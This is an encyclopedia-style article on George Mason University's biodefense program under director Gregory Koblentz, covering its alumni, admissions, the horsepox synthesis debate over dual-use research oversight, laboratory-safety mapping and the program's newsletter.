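Three doctoral graduates met in August 2024 at Wilton Park, a British government conference center, for a workshop on security and antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. The workshop had about 40 participants, according to *GMU Biodefense Alumni at Work*, an article that Bickell, a master's student, wrote for the program's own newsletter.

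Jomana Musmar, who finished in 2017, manages the council that advises the US health secretary on antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Saskia Popescu finished in 2019 and developed a hospital's preparedness program before moving to Netflix to help keep it running during the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2025 Popescu was a policy researcher at RAND and taught at George Mason and the University of Maryland. Yong-Bee Lim earned both the master's and the doctorate, finishing in 2021. Lim worked at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then became an associate director at the Federation of American Scientists.

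Some students use what they learn in jobs they already have. Stephanie Smith, a forensic scientist and chemist, completed the master's in 2017 to help protect the nation's mail, which the anthrax attacker had used in 2001.

The program also follows its students' success in the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, a part-time scheme of workshops and networking at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The newsletter names eight fellows from George Mason:

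| Year | Fellows |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | Francisco Cruz, Siddha Hover |
| 2017 | Saskia Popescu |
| 2018 | Yong-Bee Lim |
| 2019 | Justin Hurt |
| 2023 | Matthew Ferreira |
| 2025 | Janet Marroquin, Katie Dammer |

An outside institution selected the 31 fellows for 2025, and two were from the program. That is a good result for a program that awards so few degrees. But the two already worked in the field, so their selection is also evidence of whom the program attracts. Marroquin, for example, was a full-time research analyst while writing a dissertation on how Russia uses stories about vaccines in its disinformation.

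### Admissions and rankings, 2025 and 2026

Applicants to the master's no longer need to take the GRE, which the Peterson's entry lists as a requirement for both degrees. They send a written statement, a résumé, transcripts and two letters of recommendation. Master's and certificate students from Washington, D.C., and Maryland who started in fall 2023 or later can pay the equivalent of Virginia's in-state tuition. The doctoral program still admits students only in the fall. Applications for fall 2027 were scheduled to open in September 2026, according to George Mason University's *PhD Admissions*.

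The master's web page also advertises a No. 4 ranking in homeland security from *U.S. News & World Report*. That ranking is for the Schar School as a whole, not the biodefense degrees. The No. 3 ranking in the 2018 event program and the No. 2 ranking in security studies in Tysons Reporter's *You're Invited* (2020), an open-house notice, are also for the whole school. The three rankings had different category names, so they do not necessarily show a decline.

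In September 2025 the school was recruiting through information sessions and coffee meetings around Washington, Maryland and Virginia. The issue of the Pandora Report (2025) that advertised these events also covered federal cuts to science funding and the risk that researchers would leave the country. The cuts could hurt graduates' prospects at agencies that have long hired them, such as the CDC, but the university's latest job figures are too old to show this because they cover people who graduated at least two years earlier.

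## Gregory Koblentz as director, 2015 to 2026

Gregory Koblentz has directed the program since 2015, longer than any of his predecessors, and had already been its deputy director for eight years. He is a political scientist whose early work was on nuclear weapons. After graduating from Brown University in 1996, he spent a year at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, working on a guide to the spread of nuclear weapons. He earned a master's in public policy at Harvard in 1999 and a doctorate in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2004. By then he was working on biological warfare. George Mason University's *Gregory Koblentz*, a profile that includes his CV, lists a talk on the subject on November 1, 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters.

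Koblentz taught at Georgetown before George Mason hired him in 2007 as an assistant professor and deputy director of the program. Rorotoko's *Gregory D. Koblentz*, an early biography, places him in the Department of Public and International Affairs, so he has helped run the degrees for nearly all the time they have been under political scientists. He became an associate professor in 2012 and succeeded Trevor Thrall as director in 2015. He had probably become director only recently by July of that year, because an article that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted that month still called him the deputy.

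The CV gives a single list of duties for both posts: developing courses, recruiting faculty, managing admissions, running the doctoral qualifying exams and supervising doctoral students. It does not show how he and Thrall divided the work. Koblentz has also taught Biodefense Strategy and Policy and a course on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, both central to the degrees.

The program used Koblentz's writing to promote itself before he became director. Pandora Report's *Meet Your 2014 Summer Program Faculty* (2014) recommended his 2009 book *Living Weapons* to prospective students who wanted a "one book version" of the master's degree.

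### A wider idea of biosecurity

Koblentz published "Biosecurity Reconsidered: Calibrating Biological Threats and Responses" in *International Security* in 2010 and "From Biodefense to Biosecurity" in *International Affairs* in 2012. The second title also describes the program in those years, when it was adding natural outbreaks to a subject that had begun with weapons. His articles may have shaped the courses, or the two may simply have changed together. Both journals put his articles on reading lists in early 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

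### The dispute over horsepox

Koblentz's best-documented argument concerns horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus that poses little danger to people and that scientists considered extinct. In March 2017 the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine based on horsepox. With money from Tonix, researchers at the University of Alberta had recreated the virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody had previously made a virus of this family from synthetic DNA. The family includes the smallpox virus, whose only known stocks are in two laboratories designated by the World Health Organization (WHO).

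In *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017), Koblentz wrote that synthesizing the virus "crosses an important Rubicon in the field of biosecurity" and brings the return of smallpox a step closer. He also worried that such work would come to seem normal. According to ContagionLive, the remedies he proposed included WHO recommendations on national laws, as well as codes of conduct and annual training for companies that make DNA.

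DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) were less alarmed in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*. They concluded that such experiments were technically difficult and would remain so after publication, which would limit who could misuse them.

The Alberta results came out on January 19, 2018, and Koblentz responded the next day in the Pandora Report (2018) with an article titled *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight*. Dual-use research has a peaceful purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. That March, the journal *mSphere* published commentaries by Koblentz and two of his critics. In the accompanying editorial, *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*, Imperiale (2018) wrote that the journal had also invited Tonix to contribute but received no response.

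This time Koblentz concentrated on the benefits. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, argued that four things had to be true for Tonix's vaccine to deliver what the company promised, and that all four were doubtful:

- **The modern smallpox vaccine descends from horsepox.** The Alberta team had copied a strain taken from a Mongolian horse in 1976. Koblentz thought it more likely that this strain and the vaccine virus shared an ancestor.
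- **Horsepox would make a safer vaccine.** He found nothing in its genetic makeup to suggest fewer side effects.
- **Existing vaccines are not safe enough.** An older vaccine did cause heart inflammation during the American campaign of 2002-03, with 21 suspected or probable cases among 39,213 civilians, including three deaths. Newer vaccines did not have this problem, and the United States had already stockpiled 24 million doses of one of them.
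- **Someone would buy a new vaccine.** Only the US market was big enough, and since 2012 the government had said it would improve the vaccines it had instead of developing new ones.

Tonix also hoped to earn a voucher for faster federal review of a drug, and it could sell that voucher to another company. Koblentz expected such vouchers to lose value as the government issued more of them. The law that created this type of voucher was due to expire in October 2023, and he noted that a vaccine usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop.

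DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, replied best to the last two points. The newer vaccine in the American stockpile required two doses, while a horsepox vaccine might need only one, which would matter in an emergency. Stockpiled vaccines also expire, and the government might replace them with something different, so Koblentz's commercial argument depended on official plans that could change.

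Their reply on the science was weaker. They repeated the theory that the original vaccine came from horsepox but did not answer his objections to it. They also listed other possible uses for the virus, including cancer treatment, and argued that nobody can fully predict where research will lead. That is true, but the same argument would justify almost any experiment.

The two sides disagreed most about the danger. DiEuliis and Gronvall thought that recreating smallpox would take unusual skill, time and money, though they conceded that an experienced virologist could probably do it. They also thought that existing vaccine stocks would discourage an attacker. Koblentz pointed out that David Evans, who led the Alberta work, had told the WHO that the same could be done with smallpox.

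Both sides wanted experts to weigh risks and benefits before an experiment began. Koblentz blamed a gap in the American rules, which applied only to institutions that received federal money for life sciences research. Tonix had received none at the time. Privately funded projects could also avoid the scientific review that federal agencies require, and he feared that scientists planning the riskiest work would seek private money to escape that review. He proposed extending the rules to all research, whoever paid for it.

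DiEuliis and Gronvall noted that the Alberta team had consulted a university biosafety committee and Canadian officials. They added that horsepox was not a regulated pathogen, so the American rules might not have covered the work even if it had been done in the United States. If so, Koblentz's proposal, which he had called "just one small step," would not have been enough on its own.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the experiment led the federal government and DNA manufacturers to begin considering how to strengthen their checks on orders. It also rates the technical barriers lower than DiEuliis and Gronvall did, so experts still disagree about how much the experiment increased the risk.

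Koblentz kept working on oversight, testifying to a House subcommittee in April 2023 on whether science was outpacing safety policy. Two months earlier, he and Rocco Casagrande had made a similar case in *The New York Times*.

### Genome editing and high-containment laboratories

Two research collaborations addressed related questions. The first, with Stanford University, examined genome editing, the changing of selected parts of an organism's DNA with tools such as CRISPR. The Smith Richardson Foundation funded the project in 2017 and 2018. The team published a working paper on methods of assessing biotechnology's risks in December 2017 and another on ways of governing biotechnology in March 2018. Koblentz and five coauthors wrote the final report, *Editing Biosecurity*, published later in 2018. He also wrote a 2021 journal article on CRISPR and global health security.

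The second project, with King's College London, maps laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos published the first report in May 2021. It covered maximum-containment laboratories, which are rated Biosafety Level 4, one level above George Mason's own laboratory at Manassas. According to the headline of an article they wrote for *The Conversation* that June, there were 59 such laboratories worldwide, and only a quarter scored high on safety.

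The project also tracks national policies for managing biological risks, so a low score may reflect weak national rules and does not necessarily mean that a particular laboratory is unsafe. The team put its map online in 2021 and published a new report, *Global BioLabs 2023*, in March 2023. Koblentz and Lentzos wrote in *The Guardian* that laboratory safety deserved attention whether or not COVID-19 had come from a leak.

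### The summer course and the seminars

Koblentz taught in an MIT summer course, Pandemics and Bioterrorism, from 2003 to 2011. In 2012 he began directing a similar course at George Mason. He probably used his MIT experience to design it, although how much of the material carried over is unclear.

The 2014 course, called Pandemics, Bioterrorism, and International Security, ran from July 21 to 23 as part of a summer program that also covered export controls, biosurveillance and other weapons of mass destruction. By 2018 "Global Health Security" had replaced "International Security" in the title. Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Program* describes the 2018 course as a three-day, noncredit workshop taught by experts from government, business and universities. The course later moved online, according to George Mason University's *Gregory Koblentz*, in a version from about 2021.

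The program also held free public seminars. Pandora Report's *Biodefense Policy Seminars* lists 15 between March 2013 and April 2015, three in each semester. Nine had speakers who worked for a government at the time, most of them at American health, defense or homeland security agencies. Topics included Syria's chemical weapons, the West African Ebola epidemic and the needs of vulnerable people in emergencies.

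Charles Bailey, who had founded the degrees with Ken Alibek, gave the first talk on the list. He still ran the center at Manassas and its high-containment laboratory, so the scientists had stayed in touch with the policy program after the degrees moved.

Mahdi al-Jewari, an Iraqi official who helped oversee his country's obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention, was a visiting fellow in the program when he spoke at a seminar in February 2015. A year later, he and Koblentz published an article on Iraq's plans for managing biological risks.

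### The Pandora Report

The Pandora Report existed by the spring of 2014, but its founding date is uncertain. Students and faculty run it, with Koblentz as editor-in-chief. It publishes news about the program, a weekly roundup of developments in biodefense, and students' reviews of government policy. It also has outside contributors. In 2014 it introduced Keith Ward, a retired science adviser at the FBI Laboratory, as one of its writers.

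The newsletter gives students practice in writing for people who work in the field and gives Koblentz a place to respond quickly to events. His January 2018 attack on the oversight of the horsepox work appeared there, and he cited it in *mSphere* two months later.

### The anniversary and the industry's gifts

The program celebrated its 15th anniversary on December 4, 2018, with a talk by Robert Kadlec, the senior federal health official for emergency preparedness. Kadlec said biology made the world safer but "could also end the world." He also discussed lessons from the 1918-19 influenza pandemic and the government's new biodefense strategy.

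Kadlec also praised Koblentz and, according to the Pandora Report, said the program had 300 graduates and "60-plus students this year." Those numbers presumably came from the university. A total of 300 would average about 20 graduates a year, close to the 23 who finished in 2014. Many of the 218 students enrolled in 2005 would then probably never have completed a degree, unless the 300 leaves out people who earned certificates.

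On May 15, 2024, Koblentz accepted a donation to the program from the CBRNE Industry Group, an association of organizations that work on defenses against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Pandora Report (2024) said it was the second year of such gifts but did not state the amount. Koblentz has advised Nighthawk Biosciences, a company in North Carolina, on biological threats since 2021.

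These ties look much looser than Alibek's, who ran a biodefense contractor's subsidiary while he was the center's executive director. They also began several years after Koblentz criticized Tonix, so they cannot explain his position in that dispute. An industry gift could still discourage future criticism of the donors, and knowing its size would help in judging that risk.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

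In May 2025 Koblentz told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that changes to federal policy on gain-of-function research were confusing and hazardous, according to George Mason University. This research gives organisms new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.

Atlantic Council's *Pick your poison* lists Koblentz among the speakers at a meeting of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in late February 2026. According to Pandora Report (2026), he testified to the commission about state toxin weapons programs and discussed the use of epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs, to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The commission published its recommendations on toxins in May.

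His students also received recognition. George Mason University (2026) announced that Kimberly Ma, the doctoral student who had studied how officials communicate the risk of bioterrorism, had won a place in the 2026 class of the Johns Hopkins biosecurity fellowship. In April, Pandora Report (2026) reported that Christopher Quillen, a recent doctoral graduate advised by Koblentz, had won a prize for a publication at the school's first PhD awards.

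Artificial intelligence has been a minor subject for the program. The newsletter covers it mainly by summarizing other people's work, such as a 2024 meeting in Trieste where 38 experts from 32 countries discussed how AI might affect biological security. No publication on Koblentz's CV, which runs to October 2023, has AI in its title.

Koblentz has spent more of his time on chemical weapons. He has written about their use in Syria since 2013 and has advised the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organization, since 2019. In September 2026 he moderated an online briefing on how Syria's new government and other countries were dealing with the weapons' legacy. Pandora Report (2026) listed a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog among the speakers.
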